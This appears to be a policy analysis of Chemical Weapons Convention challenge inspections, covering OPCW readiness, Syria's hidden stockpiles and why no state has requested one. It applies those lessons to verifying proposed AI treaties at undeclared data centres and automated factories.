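A chemical analysis restricted to the convention's listed chemicals can miss a weapon that is not listed. The Novichok nerve agents were added only in 2020, two years after the poisoning in Salisbury, England. Epibatidine, the toxin that five European governments say killed the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny, is still not listed, although using it to kill is just as illegal.

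Logging off computers would be a greater problem at a suspected dark factory than at a pesticide plant, because inspectors may have come to examine the control software itself. At a pesticide plant, they can sample the product without seeing the software.

### Practice without a real inspection

No state had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Nor had any state requested an investigation of alleged use, a related procedure for suspected chemical attacks. No state appears to have requested a challenge inspection between then and late November 2026.

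Inspectors still train for challenge inspections. In May 2025, 13 of them went to Slovakia to practise scouting, sampling and keeping evidence secure, using live chemical agents and scenarios based on challenge inspections and attacks. In December 2024, ten people set up and ran a mobile laboratory in the Czech Republic. The OPCW says it will use the lessons to improve its procedures, but its update doesn't include results that would let outsiders judge how well the inspectors did.

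While diplomats were still negotiating the convention, Britain rehearsed challenge inspections at its own military sites and concluded that managed access could protect secrets even at very sensitive ones. The rehearsals are useful evidence that a cooperative host can meet the rules, but they cannot show how inspectors would fare against a host hiding a weapon.

The OPCW's preparations have also revealed practical problems with reaching a site at all. As of 31 May 2025:

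- 49 of the 193 members had not arranged two-year visas for inspectors or waived the need for them. Of these, 29 issued visas for a year or less, and 20 had given no usable answer.
- 51 had not designated a point of entry, although a request has to name one.
- 94 had provided standing flight clearances or information on how to speed them up, which leaves 99 that had not.
- 107 had provided no information about the radio frequencies that inspectors could use.

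If a team needed special permission to land, applying for it would warn the accused state. Inspectors also normally have to leave after seven years, so the organisation keeps losing people who know how to run unusual missions. Since November 2024, the Director-General has been able to rehire some of them.

### How Syria's hidden weapons came to light

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, weeks after rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed more than a thousand people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The Executive Council gave inspectors an unusual mandate there to inspect any site that a member state identified as part of Syria's chemical weapons programme, unless the Director-General considered the inspection unwarranted or consultations settled the matter. Members could therefore send inspectors to a suspicious Syrian site without asking for a challenge inspection.

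By May 2026, inspectors had verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared, according to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The declared chemicals that Syria shipped abroad in 2014 had been destroyed years earlier. But the declaration was incomplete. A team set up in 2014 to assess it reported 26 issues, involving potentially large quantities of undeclared agents and munitions, and Syria had resolved only seven of them by then.

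Under Bashar al-Assad, inspectors in Syria relied mainly on questions, interviews, documents and samples. In November 2018 they detected a Schedule 2 chemical at the Barzah research centre in Damascus. According to the United Nations' *Syria’s Chemical Weapons Declaration Still Inaccurate, Unfinished*, Syria had still not provided the information they wanted about it almost five years later, and attempts to arrange another round of consultations had failed. In the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General under Agenda Item 6(c)* (2025), the Director-General said Assad's government had obstructed the work for 11 years.

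The new Syrian government that took power in December 2024 let inspectors visit undeclared sites and gave them boxes of documents. Besides the 26 locations Syria had declared, the OPCW believed that more than 100 others might have been involved in the country's chemical weapons program. It had visited more than 20 locations by May 2026. In August 2025, samples from buried barrels contained a chemical warfare agent, and further samples taken in January contained a second one.

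In Syria, evidence was lost even though the new government was cooperating. In August 2025, chemical weapons experts from the Assad era told inspectors about a military base near Aleppo with 75 undeclared cylinders that might count as chemical weapons. The OPCW and the new authorities postponed a visit because the area was unsafe. When inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, they found 14 empty storage containers but no cylinders, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Syrian officials said the cylinders had been removed on 24 December and reportedly destroyed at a local scrapyard, where inspectors saw parts that might have come from them. The Syrian army opened an investigation.

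The largest discovery came in May 2026, when inspectors found dozens of aerial bombs and rockets at several undeclared sites on the northern coast and in central Syria. They also found chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. UN News' *Syria* reports that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, and that documents and access from the new government made the discovery possible.

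Syria amended its declaration in June. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed in Syria under their supervision since 2014 (Arab News, *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014*). On 26 November the Syrian state news agency announced that a first chemical missile had been destroyed (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*).

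The remaining work depends on money as well as access. Three days before the missile announcement, Reuters reported that the OPCW was short a quarter of its annual €83 million budget, mostly because the United States had not paid its full contribution. In The Straits Times' *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, said that deployments to Syria would be among the activities paused in December.

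### Why no state has asked

States have not requested challenge inspections even when they suspected violations. For years, the United States has accused Iran of breaching the convention. In November 2018 it told the other members that Iran had failed to declare both a plant for filling aerial bombs and the chemical munitions it had sent to Libya in the 1980s. It also suspected Iran of developing drugs that act on the nervous system for use as weapons. Iran denies having a chemical weapons programme. FDD's *Countering Iran's Covert Chemical Weapons Program* (2026), from a Washington think tank that favours pressure on Iran, cited a former official's claim that Iran may have used a toxic substance on protesters in January.

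One possible reason for not asking is fear of a clean result. Suppose an accuser is 80% sure that a site contains chemical weapons, and that inspectors who arrive after five days would have a 50% chance of finding them. The chance that the inspection finds nothing is:

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 60%

After an inspection that finds no violation, the accuser should still be about 67% sure of its accusation. But the accused government would announce that inspectors had cleared it, and few outsiders would work out how likely a violation still was.

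Events in Syria give this fear some support. Inspectors visited Barzah in November 2017 under a separate Council decision and reported no activity inconsistent with the convention. Five months later, the United States, Britain and France bombed the site, which they called a chemical weapons research centre. Syria and Russia cited the inspection as proof that the allegation was false. The chemical that inspectors detected there in November 2018 casts doubt on the earlier result but does not show what the laboratory was doing in 2017.

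In Iran, an inspection might be inconclusive even if it found the suspected drug, because a medical laboratory could have a lawful reason to hold small quantities of an anaesthetic. Members decided in 2021 that spraying such drugs as an aerosol is not a legitimate form of law enforcement, but inspectors would still need evidence that the laboratory intended to use them that way.

A government may also be reluctant to expose its sources, because the request goes to the Council and the accused state. This could explain American caution about Iranian research, where the main evidence might be a single informant or intercepted message. It cannot explain the silence about the munitions in Libya, because the new authorities there found them and reported them to the OPCW after Gaddafi's fall in 2011. That evidence was so old, however, that an inspection in Iran might not have added much to it. Source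 protection is also a weak explanation for Syria, since the three governments had publicly named Barzah when they bombed it.

Retaliation is a more general concern. Iran could respond by demanding access to an American chemical plant or military base, and blocking the request would take 31 votes on the Council. American law allows the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds, a right that the convention does not give. The United States would be in an awkward position if it demanded access in Iran and then refused Iran the same access. Syria had less diplomatic weight, but its ally Russia could have made a request on its behalf. No public evidence shows that fear of retaliation stopped a particular request.

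The explanation that states had easier alternatives to challenge inspections fits Syria best, because members had already given inspectors special powers there. The OPCW says that challenge inspections were designed for a different political environment, and that states have asked for other kinds of missions suited to current threats. Ukraine has received three technical assistance visits, which found the riot control agent CS in battlefield samples. Russia asked for such a visit in July 2025 but was still discussing the terms with the OPCW in March 2026. In Iran's case, the United States could impose sanctions without convincing an international inspector. In 2020 it sanctioned the Shahid Meisami Group, an Iranian research organisation it accused of working on incapacitating chemicals.

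A state can also ask the Executive Council to obtain clarification from the state it suspects. The Council has 24 hours to forward the question, the accused state has ten days to answer, and the Council then has 24 hours to pass on the reply. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the requesting state can seek further clarification and eventually a special meeting. On 5 March 2026 France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain asked Russia for clarification through the Council, and Russia replied eight days later, according to OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). The question probably concerned Navalny's death, because three weeks earlier the same five countries had accused Russia of poisoning him.

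None of these alternatives forces a state to open a particular building, nor can the OPCW do so itself. The Director-General told the Council that the Secretariat had no authority to act on its own initiative over alleged chemical weapons use in Sudan. In November 2026, Britain called on Sudan to investigate the allegations and asked members to support independent efforts to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Ukraine (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*).

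States probably haven't requested a challenge inspection in Syria mainly because they had easier alternatives. In Iran, the most plausible reason is doubt about what an inspection could prove. The lack of precedent may add to the reluctance in both cases, because after almost three decades without a request, the first one would look like an extraordinary accusation, even if the evidence justified only a visit.

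### Whether an unused right deters

Supporters can reply that the right to request an inspection can deter violations without being used. A government that might have to admit inspectors within five days may decide not to build a weapons plant, and nobody would hear about the decision. The lack of requests is consistent with this explanation, but equally consistent with every government ignoring the right.

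The record does limit how likely a violator should think a request is. If there had been a 10% chance each year that some member would request an inspection somewhere, the chance of no request in 29 years would be:

0.9²⁹ ≈ 5%

The yearly chance of a challenge inspection was therefore probably below 10%, and the risk for any one violator was lower still. A government could still fear an inspection if it expected its own case to be unusually serious. But the threat did not make Assad's government give up its undeclared munitions, even though inspectors had wider powers in Syria.

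Better evidence would have to come from inside governments. The tens of thousands of pages that Syria has handed over might show whether officials discussed a challenge inspection. If they moved weapons or reduced production because they feared one, the right to request one had some effect. If they planned the concealment in detail and never mentioned challenge inspections, that would be evidence against deterrence. Testimony from officials elsewhere who abandoned a project would be stronger, especially if documents from the time confirmed that inspections were the reason.

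Diplomats might also know of a state that opened a disputed plant after another member privately threatened to request a challenge inspection. Such a threat could have worked without leaving a public record, so the official count of requests may understate how useful the right to request inspections has been. Until someone produces such a case, deterrence is plausible but has not been observed.

### Challenge inspections in proposals for AI agreements

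The most direct adaptation of the Convention's challenge inspections to AI is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would ban the development of AI capable of destroying humanity and require monitoring of any group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents. A new technical body would verify compliance, and an Executive Council above it, initially made up of the United States and China, would approve challenge inspections.

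The draft requires consensus for all of this council's proactive decisions. If approving an inspection counts as one, either country could block an inspection on its own territory by withholding consent. The council could delegate powers to the technical body, but each member would keep a veto. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, the accused state has no vote in the OPCW council's decision, and an inspection goes ahead unless 31 council members object.

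Two rival powers may refuse to join a treaty without a veto. They could still limit the veto's effect by agreeing in advance that inspections go ahead automatically, up to an annual quota. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets no quota, but the American–Russian New START treaty allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, and the two countries carried out 328 before the pandemic interrupted them. Although those inspections covered declared nuclear forces, their regular use suggests a remedy for the stigma of the first request, because an inspection need not amount to an accusation if both sides expect to use their quota every year.

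An inspection quota also has to be large enough for the number of suspicious sites. With 18 inspections a year, a country could visit all 14 or so buildings that both methods flagged in the earlier hypothetical search for data centres. If it also had to check small groups of chips near the draft's 16-unit limit, it would have far more candidate sites than inspections.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends a narrower use of inspections, limited to the largest clusters. To protect trade secrets, inspectors might examine only randomly chosen chips or racks and check whether anyone had tampered with the remote monitoring equipment. This resembles random access under the chemical convention, but inspectors could not use it to find a hidden data centre.

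Baker and colleagues include inspections for undeclared clusters, guided by satellite images and open sources. They also suggest checking the design of declared data centres for hidden rooms, as the IAEA checks the design of nuclear plants. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes continuous joint monitoring at the gates of known data centres, with the START nuclear treaty as a precedent. According to the paper, existing fences and cameras should be largely sufficient, and the system should take less than two years to develop. Permanent monitoring would avoid the first day without traffic records, but only at sites the inspectors already knew about.

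Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a dispute over the perimeter of an undeclared site can take 72 of the 120 hours allowed between notice and access. Shortening the 12 hours of notice would do little to speed up access. If a treaty kept the convention's limits on notice and transport but required the accused state to accept the requested perimeter when the team landed, inspectors would be inside within 48 hours of the notice.

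## What inspectors could prove at a suspected automated site

Inspectors who enter an undeclared building have to determine whether the owner had to declare it (coverage), whether it has been running (operation), and whether it ran without people in charge (control). Each depends on different evidence. The evidence for coverage is mostly heavy and fixed to the ground, while much of the evidence for control is data that the owner can erase before the inspectors arrive.

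### Which finding is a violation

If a treaty requires owners to declare every robot factory above a certain size, an undeclared factory above that size is a violation even if it has never made anything. Operating a factory is not a violation by itself. Running it without people in control is a violation only if the treaty covers the site, so inspectors would first have to prove that it does. They would also have to prove that the factory has run.

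Syria's reactor is a precedent for finding a state in breach because it failed to declare a facility, as nobody had to prove what Syria meant to do with any plutonium it produced. The IAEA concluded that Syria should have declared the reactor even though, according to the allegation, it was not yet operational and contained no nuclear material. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the Board then found Syria in breach for failing to declare the construction and provide design information.

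Failure to declare is also the easiest violation to prove, because inspectors only have to measure the building and check whether it is on the list of declared facilities. They do not need to know its history or anyone's intentions.

Proving that the treaty covers a site is easier than proving control only if the treaty defines covered sites by something inspectors can measure. If it covers "factories capable of running without people", proving coverage is almost as hard as proving control. If it covers factories with more than 200 robots, an owner can remove the robots and claim that the hall was always a warehouse. A threshold based on floor area and electrical capacity would be much harder to evade, but thousands of ordinary factories would also have to file declarations.

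### How long the evidence lasts

The table lists what inspectors could look for. "Precedent" means inspectors have used similar evidence in a real case, and "inference" means nobody appears to have tested the evidence for this purpose.

| Evidence | What it helps to show | How long it lasts | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power connection | Coverage | Weeks to years | Precedent: Iraq and Syria |
| Cooling capacity | Coverage | Weeks to years | Precedent: Syria |
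| Floor loading and anchor bolts | Coverage | Until the owner relays the floor | Inference |
| Special fittings on machines | Coverage | Days | Precedent: Iraq's centrifuge programme |
| Wear and running-hour counters | Operation | Until the owner replaces the parts | Inference |
| Stock, scrap and packaging | Operation | Days | Inference |
| Maintenance and spare-parts records | Operation, perhaps control | Minutes on site; years at suppliers | Precedent: Iraq |
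| Machines without manual controls | Control | Days, until the owner fits a panel | Inference |
| Access records and staff rosters | Control | Minutes on site; years at a bank or tax office | Inference |
| Lockers, toilets, canteen | Presence of staff | Weeks | Inference |

The only precedents are for working out what a site was or what it did, so there is none for showing that people were not in control.

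### Working out what the building was for

Inspectors can use a building's power supply to identify its purpose even after the machines have gone. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay, 1992) describes the main hall at Tarmiya, which measured about 80 by 120 metres. Two buildings beside it held 132 transformers of one megawatt each, fed by a 175 MW substation on the site. The amount of power and the layout suggested that Iraq had designed the hall for electromagnetic separation.

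Inspectors can also test the owner's explanation. Syria said that the pumps near its bombed building supplied a civilian waterworks about five kilometres away. The IAEA found that no pipe had connected them to the waterworks before the bombing. Syria laid one afterwards and removed sections of the pipe that had returned water to the river. At a supposed furniture warehouse, inspectors could ask why the owner needed 10 MW of cooling and check archived images to see when the equipment was installed.

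The strength of the floor is less distinctive. A rack of recent AI servers can weigh about 1.4 tonnes and stand on about 0.7 m², or roughly 2,000 kg per square metre. Office floors are usually too weak for that, but warehouse floors can often carry more. In a robot factory, the pattern of anchor bolts would be more useful. Regular rings of bolts beside cable trenches would show where robots had stood, but not what they had made or who had been in charge of them.

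Fittings made for one task can reveal the purpose of a general-purpose machine. Iraq bought machine tools and a welder with attachments for making centrifuges, and the UN inspectors concluded that there was little doubt about their intended use. Automatic tool changers and part feeders would similarly help show that a site is covered, but not that it violates the rule on human control, since lawful automated plants have them too.

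### Showing that it has been running

The electricity meter may provide the best evidence of operation, because it records total use and the utility usually keeps its own copy. Suppose an owner says that an 8 MW factory has only been through two weeks of tests, but the meter shows that it has used 40,000 MWh:

40,000 MWh ÷ 8 MW = 5,000 hours ≈ 30 weeks

Technicians can also estimate gear wear from the iron particles in the grease, so an owner who replaced the controllers to hide the robots' running hours would have to explain why worn robots had new controllers. Scrap, packaging and half-finished goods would show what the plant made, unless the owner had removed them.

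Maintenance records could give dates and quantities. Iraq's Tarmiya site had a computerised, bar-coded inventory that generated orders for spare parts. But Iraq began moving the programme's records as soon as inspections started, and the research and production sites that inspectors visited had almost no paper. Inspectors at a dark factory should also ask for the copies held by robot makers, parts suppliers and insurers.

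### Showing that nobody was in control

Inspectors can ask an operator to stop the line, change an order and override the software. If the operator succeeds, people can control the plant that day, but it may have run without them the week before. The hardware is also ambiguous evidence of whether people run the plant. Industrial robots normally have emergency stop buttons even where no one stands beside them, and a machine with no control panel may be controlled by people in another building.

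Most of the evidence of how a site has been run is in its logs. When a machine raises an alarm, its controller can record when the alarm began, when it was cleared and under which account. If a plant had 3,000 alarms in a month and each was cleared within two seconds, as quickly at night as during the day, software almost certainly cleared them. Someone might still have been supervising the software and able to overrule it, so inspectors would also need to find out who had that authority and whether they ever used it.

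An owner could forge a log with realistic delays. The forgery would have to match the door records, the payroll and any service data the robot maker collected. No one appears to have tested whether inspectors could catch such a forgery.

Inspectors can count the chips at a data centre and install cameras to make sure the chips stay there, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes. This is good evidence that monitoring covers the chips at the site. But according to the paper, it would probably be hard to tell what kind of work the chips are doing from outside measurements such as power use, although temporary access to the code would help. If the owner has erased the code and the logs, inspectors could prove little more than that computing took place.

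### What an owner can move before the inspectors arrive

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors may have to wait up to five days after the shortest permitted notice to enter an undeclared site, and nobody has to record the traffic for the first 24 hours. The next table applies those limits to a suspected automated site.

| What the owner moves | Time needed | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
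| Data and control software | Seconds to erase, under an hour to copy | Calculation |
| Operators, brought in | Hours | Ordinary bus travel |
| 10,000 AI chips | One to three days | A documented move of ordinary servers |
| 700 robots | About six days | Assumed working speed |
| Transformers for a 10 MW site | Several days | Inference from their weight |
| Transformers for a 100 MW site | Weeks | Inference from their weight |
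| A whole building | About seven weeks | Syria's clearance of its bombed reactor |

A large AI model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, copying it elsewhere would take:

2,000,000,000,000 bytes × 8 ÷ 10,000,000,000 bits per second = 1,600 seconds ≈ 27 minutes

If the owner has encrypted the disks, destroying the key makes everything on them unreadable in seconds.

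The estimate of how quickly chips could be removed is based on Twitter, which emptied a data centre in Sacramento in December 2022. Staff had told Elon Musk it would take six to nine months, but according to Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, a crew removed more than 700 racks in three days. The previous record there was 30 in a month. At the same rate as Twitter's crew, removing 10,000 H100 chips, or about 313 racks of 32 chips each, would take about 32 hours. AI servers have more cabling and may have liquid cooling, so the work could go more slowly. Twitter also had technical problems after the move, but an owner destroying evidence may not mind such problems.

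At that rate, emptying a site with 100,000 chips would take about two weeks, so inspectors arriving on the fifth day would still find most of them. Installation can be almost as fast. Nvidia said that xAI began training on its first 100,000-chip cluster in Memphis 19 days after the first rack arrived.

No comparable figure seems to be public for robots. If a crew needed four hours to disconnect, unbolt and load each robot, 20 crews working round the clock could remove 120 a day. Emptying a plant of 700 robots would take almost six days, and only about 120 would have left before anyone had to record the traffic.

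Installation times can be a poor guide to removal times. At Tarmiya, Iraq installed about one separator a month, each with a magnet weighing over 50 tonnes. After a few rockets hit the main building early in the war, reconnaissance showed hundreds of people removing equipment. Removal can be faster because people rushing to hide a machine don't have to align it or make it work. Iraq's three-day delay at Abu Ghraib is weaker evidence about removal times, because the equipment there was already in boxes.

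### Staff on the day

An owner could bus in 200 operators the morning after the notice, days before a crew could remove the robots, so finding operators at a plant is very weak evidence of compliance. Suppose inspectors would find a full control room at 99% of compliant plants and at 95% of noncompliant plants whose owners had five days to stage one. Finding a full control room would then multiply the odds of a violation by 0.95 ÷ 0.99, or only about 0.96.

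No public record seems to exist of anyone staging a workforce for arms inspectors, but Iraq did stage a convoy. After lorries carrying calutron parts escaped from the base near Fallujah, the inspectors demanded to see them. Officials assembled what Davis and Kay call a "synthetic convoy", and the team spent two days documenting that the photographed equipment was not in it. The inspectors could show that the convoy was a substitute only because they had pictures of the original.

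At a factory, inspectors would need a record from before the inspection was announced, such as months of car counts or phone data. They could also interview operators separately. Someone who has worked there for a year should know which machine jams most often, where the spare fuses are and what happened during the last breakdown. Lockers with no personal belongings and access cards issued that week would be further signs that the staff had been brought in for the inspection.

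A careful owner would borrow experienced operators from a declared plant with the same machines, who could answer the technical questions and might have worked at the undeclared site before. But the declared plant would be short of staff, and a second inspection team visiting it at the same time might notice.

### Watching the site during the notice period

Satellite images would be most useful in the first day. The requesting state knows when it will send the request, so it can order an image for the hours before and several for the hours after, using radar at night. Removing the 313 racks by lorry, 20 to a load, would take about 16 trips. Images a few hours apart could miss many of those trips but would probably show unusual activity at the loading bays.

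In Iraq, the observations that led inspectors to the calutron parts showed more than 20 of the large discs on lorries and another 50 to 80 lorries carrying covered boxes. Similar movement at a factory would be less conclusive, because an honest owner might also remove a secret prototype before foreign inspectors arrived.

Power monitoring could reveal changes inside the building. An owner has to switch servers off to remove them, so a data centre that had drawn 10 MW for months and fell to 2 MW an hour after the inspection notice would look suspicious. If the load stayed at 10 MW until the inspectors entered, the owner had probably not removed most of the computers, although heaters could draw the same power. Power data would be much less useful at a factory where the owner had only added staff. The monitoring has to be in place before the notice, at the utility or on the line to the site,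 because a meter that inspectors install on arrival has no earlier readings to compare.

A treaty could instead let inspectors stop all movement into or out of a site as soon as they give notice. Resolution 687 gave the teams in Iraq this right, but they had no armed escort and could not enforce it at Fallujah. Even so, a lorry that left during such a freeze would at least be clear evidence of a breach. The owner could still erase data inside the site.

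### Refusal and delay

An owner who refuses entry may be hiding a violation, protecting a trade secret or afraid of an attack. How much a refusal should count depends on how often innocent owners refuse. Take a site with a 25% chance of being a violation, and suppose 60% of violators would refuse:

- If 10% of innocent owners would also refuse, a refusal raises the chance of a violation to 67%.
- If 40% of innocent owners would refuse, it rises only to 33%.

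A regime can respond to a refusal by presuming that the site breaks the rules or by treating the refusal as a separate, procedural breach. Baker and colleagues mention both responses and cite nuclear non-proliferation as a precedent for the presumption.

Russia's refusal to allow inspections breached the New START treaty, even though the United States did not claim that Russia had too many warheads. In January 2023 the State Department reported that it could not certify Russia's compliance, partly because of this refusal, according to the Arms Control Association. The same report judged that Russia had probably stayed under the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads at the end of 2022, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

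The IAEA was more cautious about Syria, giving no assessment of the three related places that Syria had refused to open. In its resolution, the Board noted Syria's lack of cooperation "with serious concern", but its finding of non-compliance was about the undeclared reactor (IAEA, 2011). Given what inspectors have since linked to two of those places, the agency could reasonably have drawn a stronger conclusion from the refusal. It acknowledged in its 2011 report that absolute proof is impossible and that it has to draw "reasonable" inferences.

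The argument for making refusal a breach is that otherwise a violator would always do better to refuse than to be caught. Refusal is also easy to prove, because the inspectors arrived and were not let in. The argument against is that a hostile state could demand access to the places its rival is least able to open, then accuse the rival of cheating. Russia, for example, complained that the United States was denying it equal access for inspections. A formal finding can also end cooperation. A few weeks after the American report, Russia suspended its participation in New START.

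Treating a refusal of access as a procedural breach with a limited penalty seems better than automatically presuming guilt. The regime could then judge the original accusation on all the evidence, including whether the owner offered a reasonable alternative. An owner who closes the production hall to inspectors but lets them measure the substation and examine the staff records is much less suspicious than one who closes everything.

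A delay should be judged by what the owner could have done in that time. An owner could destroy the logs in an hour and empty a 10 MW data centre in three days, but could not remove a large substation in either time. After a three-day delay, inspectors could still prove that the treaty covered the site, even if they could no longer show who controlled it.

### Private property and trade secrets

A government may agree to an inspection that a building's owner opposes. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 22*, which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention in American law, the owner may withhold consent "for any reason or no reason". The government then needs a warrant from a judge. For a routine inspection of a declared plant, it must show that the plant is subject to inspection and that the selection followed the agreed procedures. For a challenge inspection, it needs a criminal search warrant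 based on probable cause to believe that somebody has broken the law.

The legal barrier is therefore higher at the sites where inspectors know least. In the earlier example, a 2% chance of a violation was enough to make a visit worthwhile, but it would probably not persuade a judge. Random visits to undeclared buildings would be practically impossible without the owners' consent. But once a challenge inspection has legal authority, wilfully obstructing it is an offence.

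The law also bars inspectors from examining personnel, research and pricing data unless the convention requires it, though they may examine relevant controls, processes and records. This exclusion matters little when inspectors are looking for nerve agent, but at an automated factory, personnel data could be the main evidence of whether anyone was in control. A treaty covering such factories would therefore have to name staff rosters and access records as open to inspection.

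Australian law is more favourable to inspectors. Under the *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 1994*, as originally passed, an owner can also insist on a warrant for a challenge inspection, but the magistrate only has to find that using the inspection powers is "reasonably necessary". Inspectors may question staff, copy documents and operate electronic equipment on the site, which are the powers a team would need to examine a control system.

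Owners would have good reason to worry about such access, because control software may contain the plant's most valuable secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes the general problem as a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors may not need the software itself to assess human control of the plant. An owner could cover the product names and machine settings and show only the times of commands and alarms, and the accounts that issued or cleared them.

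The two sides could also copy the full logs to a disk when the team arrived, seal the disk and leave it at the site. If a dispute followed, they could open it under agreed rules. The seal would prevent later changes without revealing the owner's secrets to the inspectors, but the disk would not include anything the owner had erased between the notice and the team's arrival.
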